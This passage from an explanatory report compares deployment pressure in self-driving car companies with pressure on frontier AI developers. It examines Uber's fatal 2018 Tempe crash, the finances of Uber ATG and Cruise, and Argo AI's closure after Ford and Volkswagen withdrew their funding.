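# What the collapse of self-driving car companies shows about pressure to deploy frontier AI

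## What is deployment pressure, and why did self-driving companies face it?

Deployment pressure is any force that pushes a company to release or expand a system sooner than its safety evidence supports. In the self-driving car industry, it came mainly from funds running out, deadlines that managers had promised to investors or a parent company, and fear of a rival. Between 2018 and 2024, several of the best-funded companies changed hands, closed or lost their backing. They included Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG); Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen financed; and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Waymo, which began in 2009 as a project inside Google, outlasted them.

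Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People compare self-driving companies with them because both have spent other people's money for years on systems whose safety is hard to establish before the public uses them. Both have also raced against competitors, so an executive who waits for better evidence of safety may lose funding or a lead.

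### Testing with a safety driver

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that drives a vehicle without human control. The most detailed public description of how a company tests one is in the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's test cars carried a laser scanner on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras, and could drive themselves only on routes the company had already mapped. The software detected nearby objects, classified each as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or something unknown, predicted where each would go, and adjusted the car's path. Engineers used recordings from the drives to improve the software.

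A safety driver, whom the NTSB calls a vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel. Uber required this person to watch the road and the system, keep both hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. This is hard because people pay less attention when a machine works well for long stretches. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes a 2013 Google test in which an employee who was supposed to be supervising a highway system fell asleep at about 55 mph, and Google shut the project down. A safety driver may therefore become a weaker safeguard as the system gets better.

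How much a person must do depends on the type of system. The standard classification, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and uses the term "automated driving system" only for Levels 3 and above. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed together, but the driver must keep watching the road. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." A Level 4 system drives by itself within set areas and conditions, and nobody in the car has to be ready to help.

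A carmaker can sell a Level 2 system while it is still imperfect, because the customer supervises it for free. Most of the companies in this history were aiming for Level 4, and they had to pay someone to supervise until they reached it.

The companies measured progress in miles per intervention, the average distance a test vehicle travels before its safety driver has to take over. Uber's drivers were taking over about once a mile in early March 2017, according to an internal document described in BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. A year later Uber was still missing its target of 13 miles, while Waymo's cars had averaged almost 5,600 in 2017, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*.

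A gap that large is hard to explain away, but the measure is a poor way to compare companies whose results are closer. A safety driver may take over to avoid a collision or merely to deal with a technical fault, and a company that tests on quiet suburban roads will look better than one that tests downtown. California has required companies to report such takeovers since 2014, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cautions in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies." In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the DMV supported dropping the reports, partly because companies were reporting so many routine events with no bearing on safety. Investors in the boom years thus had no dependable public measure of how safe a system was, and could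 much more easily see whether a company had launched or missed its launch date.

### Why revenue waits for the driver to leave

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by an automated driving system. With a safety driver aboard, it has all the costs of an ordinary taxi, including the driver's wages, plus the cost of sensors, computers and engineers. According to the NTSB, Uber employed 254 vehicle operators and 16 supervisors for 40 test cars in Tempe, or more than six operators per car. The cars earned no revenue, because Uber had offered free rides during earlier testing and stopped carrying passengers in them in November 2017.

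California also restricted fares. Companies may not charge for any ride in a test vehicle, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The commission created separate programs that allowed fares in November 2020, but did not issue the first permits to charge passengers with a safety driver present until February 2022, to Cruise and Waymo. Cruise's permit covered selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph (CPUC, 2022). Night fares from part of one city could not have supported a large engineering company, especially after paying the safety drivers.

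Driverless cars still need human labor. The safety researcher Koopman explains in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that the cars rely on remote staff when they meet something they cannot handle. They also need cleaning and refueling, and DSHR's Blog (2023) argued that Cruise's remote staff would cost more than the drivers they replaced. Companies must also spend money on expansion before the first ride. *Here at Last*, a study by the consultancy BCG, puts the typical investment needed to open in a new US city at $15 million to $30 million, and estimates that approval for service without a safety driver can take about two years.

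Still, a company has little chance of making money unless it removes the safety drivers from its cars. This makes the financial pressure a safety matter, because removing the driver also removes the last person in the car who could prevent a crash. California's current rules are meant to slow that step. Under regulations announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a developer of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. It must also submit a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe.

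### Burn rate, runway and the people who pay

Until a company's revenue covers its costs, it depends on investors' money. Its burn rate is the cash it spends each month beyond what it takes in, and its runway is how long its remaining cash will last at that rate. A startup that has $120 million in the bank, spends $11 million a month and earns $1 million a month has a burn rate of $10 million a month and a runway of twelve months. If it opens a second test site that costs another $5 million a month, the runway shrinks to eight months. If finding new investors takes six months, managers have only two months to produce something worth showing them.

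Uber's self-driving unit spent $230 million on research and development in 2016, $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018, or about $38 million a month by the last year, according to the trade publication Carrier Management. These figures include other projects, such as flying cars. Cruise spent $728 million in 2018. By late 2023, GM had been spending an average of $588 million a quarter on Cruise, or nearly $200 million a month, according to DSHR's Blog.

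Costs kept growing partly because early progress was misleading. Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, who founded the self-driving truck company Starsky Robotics, wrote when it closed that the industry had expected exponential improvement but had instead met exponential increases in the cost of improving. *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown* (Crowe, 2020) reports his explanation that the remaining errors lay in rare situations, and that useful new examples of these became harder to find as a system improved. His account calls for some caution because he was explaining the failure of his own company. But a co-founder of another self-driving company took a similar view of the costs in the newsletter Apperceptive, which describes the $15 billion that Cruise had raised as "trying to get it done on the cheap."

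Three kinds of backer met these bills, and each could stop in its own way.

A corporate parent, such as GM for Cruise or Alphabet (Google's parent company) for Waymo, funds its self-driving company from its wider business, so it can absorb losses that would bankrupt a startup. Its executives can also end that funding with a single decision, for reasons that may have little to do with how well the cars drive. Argo AI shut down at once when Ford and Volkswagen announced in October 2022 that they would end their investments (Streetsblog USA, 2022, *Why the Argo Shut Down Is a Bad Sign For America's AV*). A parent or its subsidiary can also cut back without shutting down. Cruise reportedly laid off nearly 8% of its staff during the pandemic, while a spokesperson pointed to "billions in the bank" (Vanian, 2020, *Self-driving car companies hit the pandemic speed bump*).

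Venture investors buy stakes in young companies in rounds, so a startup has to persuade them to invest again every year or two. They can end a company by declining to fund the next round. Starsky raised $16.5 million in March 2018 from a group led by Shasta Ventures, but a further $20 million round failed in November 2019. The company then furloughed most of its employees, and by March 2020 it was closing.

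Public shareholders cannot ask for their money back, but they can sell their shares. A falling share price makes raising cash by issuing new shares more expensive and gives managers a reason to cut whatever is losing the most money. Aurora, a self-driving company, went public by merging with a listed shell company, and Apperceptive describes it as struggling to find enough capital afterwards. Uber warned prospective shareholders in 2019 that its losses would rise partly because of self-driving costs. By then it had cut quarterly research spending in its self-driving unit from $129 million to $89 million. The coming share sale may not have caused the cut, since the Tempe crash had kept Uber's test cars off public roads for most of 2018.

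A company could depend on more than one of these groups. In 2019 ATG took $1 billion from the investment firm SoftBank and the Japanese companies Toyota and Denso while remaining part of Uber. When Uber sold the unit to Aurora in December 2020, the deal valued it at about $4 billion, 45% less than its 2019 valuation, according to Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020). Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal, according to Chapman and Hull's *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (2020).

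### Promised dates and rivals

A company with plenty of cash can still come under pressure from a date it has announced. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said "you can count on one hand" the years before people could experience self-driving cars (Mountain View Voice, *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars*, 2012). Ford (2017) announced that it would invest $1 billion in Argo AI over five years and that a fully autonomous vehicle was "coming in 2021." In November 2017 GM told investors that it would start a self-driving ride service in big cities in 2019.

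Some of these promises were more binding than others. Brin was speaking at the signing of a state law, while GM gave its date at an investor event, where shareholders could hold managers to it. *GM Plans to Debut Self-Driving Cars for Ride-Sharing in 2019* (Vanian, 2017) reports that GM's president, Dan Ammann, told the same audience that passenger safety would be "the deciding factor" in when to take the driver out. GM had therefore given investors a target year without knowing whether its cars would be safe enough by then. Others were optimistic too, including a financial analyst whose "conservative prediction" was 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. Cruise missed the 2019 target and did not get a California permit to charge fares until 2022.

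The third source of pressure, fear of a rival, could affect even a company with enough money and no deadline. According to Apperceptive, dozens and possibly hundreds of startups in 2016 were chasing a market that people imagined would be worth a trillion dollars, and investors were betting on who would win a race to launch robotaxis in cities. GM's target was two years ahead of Ford's, as Jenkins (2017) pointed out in *GM Wants to Bring an Uber-Like Self-Driving Car Service to Big Cities* on the day of the announcement. Uber's core business was under threat because a competitor without drivers to pay could undercut its fares. Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and its chief executive when its self-driving work began, called autonomous vehicles "existential" for the company. Uber conceded in its 2019 share-sale filing that it had fallen behind competitors who might take its customers with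 lower prices, according to Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019).

A company that wrongly believes it is in a close race feels just as much pressure to deploy as one that is right. Contrary Research's *The Trillion Dollar Battle to Build a Robotaxi Empire* quotes Kalanick as saying in March 2025 that Uber had been behind only Waymo and "probably catching up." Uber's cars averaged fewer than 13 miles per intervention and Waymo's about 5,600, so it is hard to believe that Uber was catching up, even though miles per intervention is a weak measure.

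### Five companies side by side

The five companies below recur throughout this history. Their money figures are not directly comparable, because Uber's is research spending, Argo's is one backer's opening pledge, and those for Cruise and Starsky are funds raised. The figures therefore show little beyond the scale of each effort. Starsky's total comes from FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky's failure*.

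| Company | Backer | Approximate money | First promised launch | Most serious incident | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber ATG | Uber; later also SoftBank, Toyota and Denso | $1.1 billion in 2016–2018, including some other projects | Unclear; tests with passengers began in 2016 | Test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, March 2018 | Uber transferred it to Aurora, December 2020 |
| Argo AI | Ford and Volkswagen | $1 billion pledged by Ford in 2017; total higher | 2021 | None that forced its closure | Closed in October 2022 when both backers withdrew |
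| Cruise | GM, with outside investors including SoftBank | $15 billion raised by 2023, according to Apperceptive | 2019 | Car dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet, October 2023 | GM stopped funding its robotaxis, December 2024 |
| Starsky Robotics | Venture investors | $20 million raised | Unclear | None known | Ran out of money and closed, March 2020 |
| Waymo | Alphabet | Undisclosed as of 2019 | About 2017, from Brin's 2012 remark | Car struck a child, causing minor injuries, January 2026; the gravest case that Skeptic describes | Still runs driverless taxis |

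## Did pressure to show progress contribute to Uber's fatal crash in 2018?

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across the road. She was probably the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. Federal investigators reconstructed the crash almost second by second and blamed an inattentive safety driver and Uber's inadequate safety culture. They did not determine whether pressure to show progress had made the company careless. The evidence that it did comes mostly from journalists and employees, and is stronger for some of Uber's decisions than for others.

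### What ATG had to prove

Travis Kalanick believed that self-driving cars were "existential" for Uber. In August 2016 he told Carson, in *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars*, that if a rival got there first with a far cheaper or better ride service, "then Uber is no longer a thing." Much of the saving would come from removing the driver, whom he once called the "other dude in the car," according to The Star (2019). Kalanick admitted that Uber was still catching up, that some of the technology did not yet exist, and that he could not say when it would be ready, but he was sure that Uber had to be at least tied for first. That same week Uber announced a $300 million deal with Volvo and the purchase of Otto, a self-driving truck startup. Kokalitcheva (2016) attributed this aggressiveness to his view of the business as a zero-sum game. An executive who believes that coming second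 would destroy the company will find any delay hard to accept, including a delay for safety.

Dara Khosrowshahi, who replaced Kalanick in August 2017, was less committed to ATG. He considered closing it before deciding that it mattered to Uber's long-term prospects, according to a New York Times passage quoted by Boing Boing (2018). The team in Arizona saw his planned visit in April 2018 as a critical opportunity and wanted to take him on a ride without anyone having to touch the controls.

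Later that year Business Insider interviewed seven current and former ATG employees and read internal emails and meeting notes. Its sources said the unit's leaders still feared that Khosrowshahi might cancel the project, and that people talked about "Dara's ride," which never took place. The leaders had a lot to lose, since employees put directors' pay at around $1 million a year.

ATG also had a deadline to start a self-driving car service in Arizona by December 2018, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018), which drew on the Times investigation. That was earlier than Uber's public goal of mid-2019, reported in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free* (Matousek).

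The cars were far from ready. *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018) drew on 100 pages of company documents and two people who knew the Arizona operation. It reported that ATG was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per intervention, and that its cars had trouble in construction zones and beside tall vehicles. Most interventions probably didn't prevent a serious accident. A year earlier, drivers took over about once a mile but needed to prevent a serious accident only about once every 200 miles (Fortune, 2017). Still, a demonstration ride with no interventions would have been unusually good for these cars.

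ATG's total test mileage grew fast, from one million miles by September 2017 to more than three million by the time of the crash, Matousek reported. Some employees also earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, according to Business Insider's sources. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had since abolished them. But in its safety report after the crash, the company conceded that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives." If managers judge a program by how far its cars drive without help, a safety driver may hesitate to take over.

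### How the crash happened

The car was a Volvo SUV that ATG had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, which ATG's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. Shortly before 10 p.m., it was traveling at about 45 mph when Herzberg began to cross from the median, where there was no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from the car's records.

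| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 44.8 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | Either stationary or traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then traveling along the next lane |
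| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer around; one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Pause ends; alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | Safety driver takes the steering wheel |

The changing classifications mattered because the software used them to predict movement. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Each time the classification changed, it also discarded the record of where the object had been. As a result, it never detected that something was moving steadily across the road.

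ATG had not programmed the system to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The system could predict such a crossing only if it recognized someone as a pedestrian and kept tracking them. Yet ATG's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the company trained them for such encounters.

By the time the software calculated that Herzberg was in the car's path, only hard braking could have helped. ATG had limited automatic braking to 7 meters per second squared. A car traveling at 43 mph needs nearly 90 feet to stop at that rate, and Herzberg was less than 75 feet away. Instead of braking, the software began a one-second pause, which ATG called action suppression, so that it could check for a false alarm and the safety driver could take over. The software did not warn the driver that the pause had begun.

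ATG had designed the car to brake after that second if it could still avoid a collision without exceeding its braking limit. Otherwise, the car would sound an alarm and slow down gently rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The safety driver was the remaining safeguard. According to investigators, she had propped her phone low in the center console, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down toward the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with roughly one second left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

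Her distraction was a serious breach of the rules, but the work was also monotonous, because ATG's system drove fairly well even though it still needed constant supervision. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. A lap took a little over 20 minutes, so even a car that met ATG's modest target of 13 miles between interventions would have needed its safety driver only about once every half hour.

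The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever ATG's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, tested the standard car on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

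### The decisions the investigators criticized

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road and the system. It found that ATG contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising safety drivers weakly and failing to guard against complacency among them, and it traced all three failures to the unit's inadequate safety culture. Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing were also listed as contributing factors.

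ATG's most important decision was to remove the second safety driver. Until the fall of 2017, two people rode in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. In September and October, ATG gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. The company told the NTSB that this was an operational decision to allow more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough for one person. An Uber spokesperson, quoted by Matousek, said that the company made the change slowly and that the second employee had been there to collect feedback rather than to ensure safety.

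The NTSB accepted that the tablet had simplified the work, but not that the change was harmless. The remaining driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, even if rarely. A colleague in the next seat might have spotted a hazard, and their presence would have reminded the driver to stay alert, whatever the job description was. ATG also encouraged its drivers to report one another's violations, and this driver probably would not have watched a show beside someone who might report her. According to Matousek, some employees had told managers at the time that a person working alone would find it harder to stay aware over long periods.

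With only one person in the car, ATG needed another way to check that the driver was paying attention. It had cameras pointing at the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company found that 18 drivers had broken its rule against using a phone while operating a vehicle. Its policy was to dismiss anyone who did so, but it dismissed nine of them and gave the other nine more training. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the driver in the Tempe crash before the crash happened. In the last quarter of 2017, she had received a reward for her overall performance.

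The investigators treated the braking design and the disabled Volvo system as part of the same problem. Each decision had a technical reason. ATG feared that false alarms would make its cars brake or swerve violently. Volvo and ATG both said that their radars might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Experimental systems are bound to have such limitations, but the NTSB objected that ATG had removed one safeguard after another without making up for them, so that by March 2018 safety depended almost entirely on one person's attention.

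ATG had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations managed safety in addition to other duties, and had no experience in safety management. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety*, employees instead had a list of company values, which included "a bias for action" and the idea that "failure makes us smarter."

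ATG corrected many of these faults within nine months of the crash. When it resumed road tests in December 2018, it had put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that alerted supervisors when a driver looked away. It had also changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. In a simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, ATG's system recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. ATG ran that simulation itself, knowing what had gone wrong. Still, the speed of the changes suggests that the company could have had adequate safeguards in place before the crash. The NTSB urged ATG to finish building a formal safety management system, and also made recommendations to regulators.

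### Robbie Miller's warning

On March 13, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing operations, emailed seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, the head of the unit, and Jon Thomason, its vice president of software. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* made the email public that December.

Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage," usually because of poor behavior by the safety driver or the technology. He reported that a car was damaged "nearly every other day in February," that several drivers seemed not to have been properly vetted or trained, and that even repeated infractions rarely led to dismissal (Corbett, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, 2018). He also wrote that ATG "shouldn't be hitting things every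 15,000 miles" (SiliconANGLE, *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash*, 2018). According to Smart Cities Dive, he said interventions occurred every one to three miles, far short of the 13-mile target, and complained that the company had been slow to investigate several accidents, including one in which a car drove onto a sidewalk.

These figures are hard to reconcile with ATG's own records, which listed only 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before Tempe. In 33 of those, another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The two counts may differ because ATG's covered only cars that were driving themselves, while Miller's may have included minor damage and cars under human control. Miller's figures are roughly consistent with each other. ATG's fleet drove about two million miles between September 2017 and the crash, so hitting something every 15,000 miles would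 mean around 20 collisions a month. The NTSB found that ATG kept half of the drivers it caught using phones, which lends some support to his complaint about discipline.

Miller proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). He also thought ATG could cut its fleet by as much as 85% without slowing its software development, because it was already collecting "more than enough data," as The Verge (2018) reported. The only direct reply he received was from his manager, who assured him that someone would look into the issues. Uber later said it had considered his concerns in its safety review after the crash.

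Miller's email is valuable because he wrote it before anyone had died, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. Five days was very little time to retrain drivers or reorganize a department, though executives could have ordered a pause in testing within hours. The email is only one manager's assessment, and he left Uber that same month. It is mainly about a careless organization, and in the published extracts he does not blame the launch date or the chief executive's visit. His remark about the fleet is still relevant to pressure, because if ATG already had more data than it needed, the engineering case for putting more cars on the road with fewer people in them was weak.

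### How good is the evidence about motive?

In its findings, the NTSB did not mention ATG's funding, its planned launch or Khosrowshahi's ride. These may still have contributed, since the investigators could explain the crash and work to prevent another without finding out what the managers had hoped to gain. But a weak safety culture does not prove there was financial pressure, because companies also neglect safety through inexperience, overconfidence and poor organization. One engineer who had worked closely with Meyhofer told Business Insider that the real problem was poor communication, with one team not knowing that another had disabled a feature.

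Uber spent $384 million on research and development for ATG and related projects in 2017, so it could have afforded a safety manager. If pressure contributed to the crash, it came from a deadline, a rival or anxious managers rather than a shortage of money.

The strongest evidence of such pressure concerns the removal of the second safety driver. Uber said the change allowed it to run more test cars. Matousek, summarizing the Times investigation, describes the change as part of a push to get ATG ready to launch a ride service "as quickly as possible." The fleet's total mileage then tripled in about six months. Business Insider's sources also said that using one driver per car let the company log more miles without hiring twice as many people.

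Brad Templeton, a commentator on self-driving cars, explains in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* (Brad Ideas) why Uber's cut to one safety driver per car points to haste rather than thrift. Safety drivers are much easier to find than test cars are to build, so a well-funded team can normally hire as many as it needs. Cutting to one driver helps mainly if the team wants to do more testing at once and cannot wait to recruit and train people.

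Templeton goes further and says it is confirmed that ATG made the cut because of the big demonstration. Business Insider's article does not establish that. It ties the change to mileage, and the change began in September 2017, about two months before the earliest document it describes about the demonstration. The planned launch is a better explanation. Pressure to test more, sooner, very probably contributed to the decision to leave one person alone in the car, which the NTSB concluded made testing more dangerous.

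The evidence about the braking system is more ambiguous. In November 2017, according to Business Insider, a member of ATG's product team sent engineers a document on ride quality that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a large demonstration planned for the end of the year. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They restored some of the swerving a few weeks later, but not the hard braking.

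The engineers gave safety as their reason for limiting hard braking, although the sequence of events looks damning. A car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind, and they expected the safety driver to have already reacted to any real danger. One of Business Insider's sources pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. Either motive would have led to the same design, because false alarms are both dangerous and unpleasant. Business Insider claimed only that a wish to please the boss "may" have been part of the reason, and its sources disagreed about how deliberate the mistakes had been. It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that the prospect of a smoother ride influenced the engineers' decision.

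There is hardly any evidence that pressure led ATG to disable the Volvo system. Volvo and ATG agreed on the technical reasons, and nobody in the published accounts links the decision to a deadline. A less hurried team might have solved the radar problem, as ATG later did, before driving at 45 mph at night, but that is an inference from what happened afterward.

Uber's leaders rejected parts of the Business Insider account without answering it in detail. At a staff meeting in November 2018, transcribed in Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, Meyhofer said journalists had gone to former employees for "sensational bits" and cited an internal survey as proof of a healthy culture. Khosrowshahi called the publication sensational and denied that the article gave a true picture of ATG, but he also said "we have screwed up" and that the company was radically changing how it developed and tested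 its cars. Uber still wanted to show progress after the crash. Business Insider saw documents from September 2018, when ATG's self-driving tests were still suspended, which told Meyhofer's senior team that the unit had to show off some achievement in public by 2019.

### From the crash to the sale

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. The company left the state in May 2018. *Uber ends self-driving program in Arizona after fatal crash* (Liedtke, 2018) attributed that decision to Herzberg's death. Uber dismissed 300 test drivers there, according to Fortune (2018).

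Uber nevertheless increased its research spending on ATG and related projects again in 2018, to $457 million, even though the cars were off the road for most of that year. Business Insider's sources gave higher figures, from $600 million to nearly $1 billion a year, perhaps because they counted costs other than research. Uber as a whole lost nearly $1 billion in one quarter of 2018, so ATG's research accounted for roughly an eighth of what the company was losing.

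In April 2019, thirteen months after the crash, SoftBank, Toyota and Denso agreed to invest $1 billion in ATG, valuing it at $7.25 billion. Its valuation had fallen to about $4 billion by the time Uber transferred it to Aurora in December 2020. Uber took payment in Aurora shares (Fortune, 2026) and also invested $400 million in Aurora, so it was in effect paying another company to take over the work in return for a stake in the result.

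The crash cannot explain all of this fall in value, because those who invested in April 2019 already knew about it. But they may have underestimated how long the recovery would take. Before the crash, ATG had been testing in five places at up to 45 mph. In November 2019 it was still testing only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph, and it did not expect to finish its new safety management system until 2024. The crash had set the unit back by well over a year while its rivals kept testing, which probably made ATG less valuable and easier to give up.

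Uber's public listing in May 2019 added a different pressure. The prospect of replacing drivers helped sell the shares because it offered a way to lower fares and raise profits. But once the shares were trading, ATG's costs appeared in Uber's accounts while shareholders were waiting for the company to make money. Uber had brought in the outside investors only weeks before the listing, which suggests that it wanted others to share the costs. The listing gave Uber a lasting reason to get rid of ATG, but does not explain why it waited another nineteen months.

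The pandemic explains the timing better. In 2020 it took away much of the ride-hailing business that supported ATG, just as the unit was using up its $1 billion of outside money. At the 2018 rate of spending, that money would have lasted about 26 months, and Uber made the deal with Aurora after 20 months. Uber would soon have had to find new investors or go back to paying the whole cost itself. It also gave up its flying-taxi project in December 2020, which suggests it was dropping expensive long-term projects in general, not just the one involved in a fatal crash.

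Most likely, the crash left ATG far behind, Uber's listing made the unit's losses harder to defend, and the pandemic forced a decision. It is unclear how much each factor mattered, because ATG was already well behind Waymo before the crash and might have lost its funding anyway. Leaving cost Uber less than staying would have. It invested $400 million in Aurora, less than it had spent on self-driving research and related projects in 2018 alone.

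## Why did Argo AI close when no accident forced it to?

Argo AI announced on October 26, 2022 that it was shutting down, five months after it first ran cars in Miami and Austin with nobody behind the wheel. It had no known crash like the one in Tempe, but its two main owners, Ford and Volkswagen, had decided to spend their money on other things. The effect of losing its backers is therefore easier to see at Argo than at Uber's ATG, where it is hard to separate from the damage done by the accident.

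### From Ford's pledge to the closure

Bryan Salesky, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, and Peter Rander, who had worked on Uber's, founded Argo in Pittsburgh in late 2016. When Ford (2017) announced its $1 billion investment, it said that Argo would operate "with substantial independence." Ford would own most of the company, but its executives would hold only two of the five board seats, with two for the founders and one for an independent director. Argo would write the software and Ford would build the vehicle, which was due to be ready for a commercial ride or delivery service in 2021. Ford had given the public this date even though the software team was still forming. Argo expected to have about 200 staff by the end of 2017.

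Volkswagen agreed in July 2019 to share control of Argo (BusinessLIVE, 2022). It contributed $1 billion in cash and its own self-driving unit, valued at $1.6 billion (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022, *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*). By the end, Ford and Volkswagen each owned about 39% of Argo, the ride-hailing company Lyft about 2%, and the founders and employees the rest (Lienert and White, 2022, *Ford posts loss, takes sharp turn away from automated driving*).

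Argo missed the 2021 target. By July of that year, Ford was planning to launch in 2022, probably in Miami or Austin, and the two carmakers had invested nearly $4 billion in cash and intellectual property, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Could the 'Pittsburgh left' help Argo AI win the self-driving car race?* (2021). Argo was also considering selling shares to the public, which would have given it money that neither carmaker controlled, but the sale never happened. Ford later said that Argo had failed to attract new investors.

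When Ford decided to close Argo, it took a $2.7 billion write-down on its investment. A write-down, or impairment, is the loss a company records when it decides that an investment is worth less than the estimated value in its accounts. No cash leaves the company at that point. The write-down turned what would have been a profitable quarter for Ford into a net loss of $827 million. The decision to close Argo caused that loss, so the loss cannot have been the reason for the decision. Ford also wrote off a cash investment of about $500 million, the Associated Press (2022) reported, and Volkswagen took a write-down of €1.9 billion.

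### What Ford told its investors

Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, explained the decision to financial analysts the same day. In Ford's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022), he cited an estimate that more than $100 billion had gone into Level 4 driving, "and yet, no one has defined a profitable business model at scale." He gave no source for the figure, which covered the whole industry, and Argo accounted for less than a twentieth of it. His remark was about financial returns. He did not say that Argo's cars were unsafe, and he said Ford still believed in Level 4.

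He expected profits to take so long partly because software was only one of the costs. A robotaxi operator also has to buy a large fleet, build depots, map every area it serves and market the service. The operator would also need human drivers for bad weather, which still stopped the cars. John Lawler, the chief financial officer, said it would take more than five years to build a meaningful business.

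Driver assistance offered a quicker return. Ford already sold BlueCruise, a Level 2 system for approved highways. It wanted to improve BlueCruise and then add Level 3, in which drivers can look away but have to take over when the car alerts them. Ford could sell these features in cars it was going to build anyway, without running a taxi service.

Lawler told the analysts that Ford was "not capital constrained," and the company had $32 billion in cash. Doug Field, who led Ford's advanced technology, said he worried more about a shortage of talented people. Ford planned to move several hundred Argo employees to driver assistance, so closing Argo freed engineers as well as cash. Farley said the biggest factor in the decision was growing confidence in Argo's engineers and Ford's own. That explanation was convenient on the day of a $2.7 billion write-down, but the plan to hire Argo's staff gives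 it some support.

### Argo's safety record

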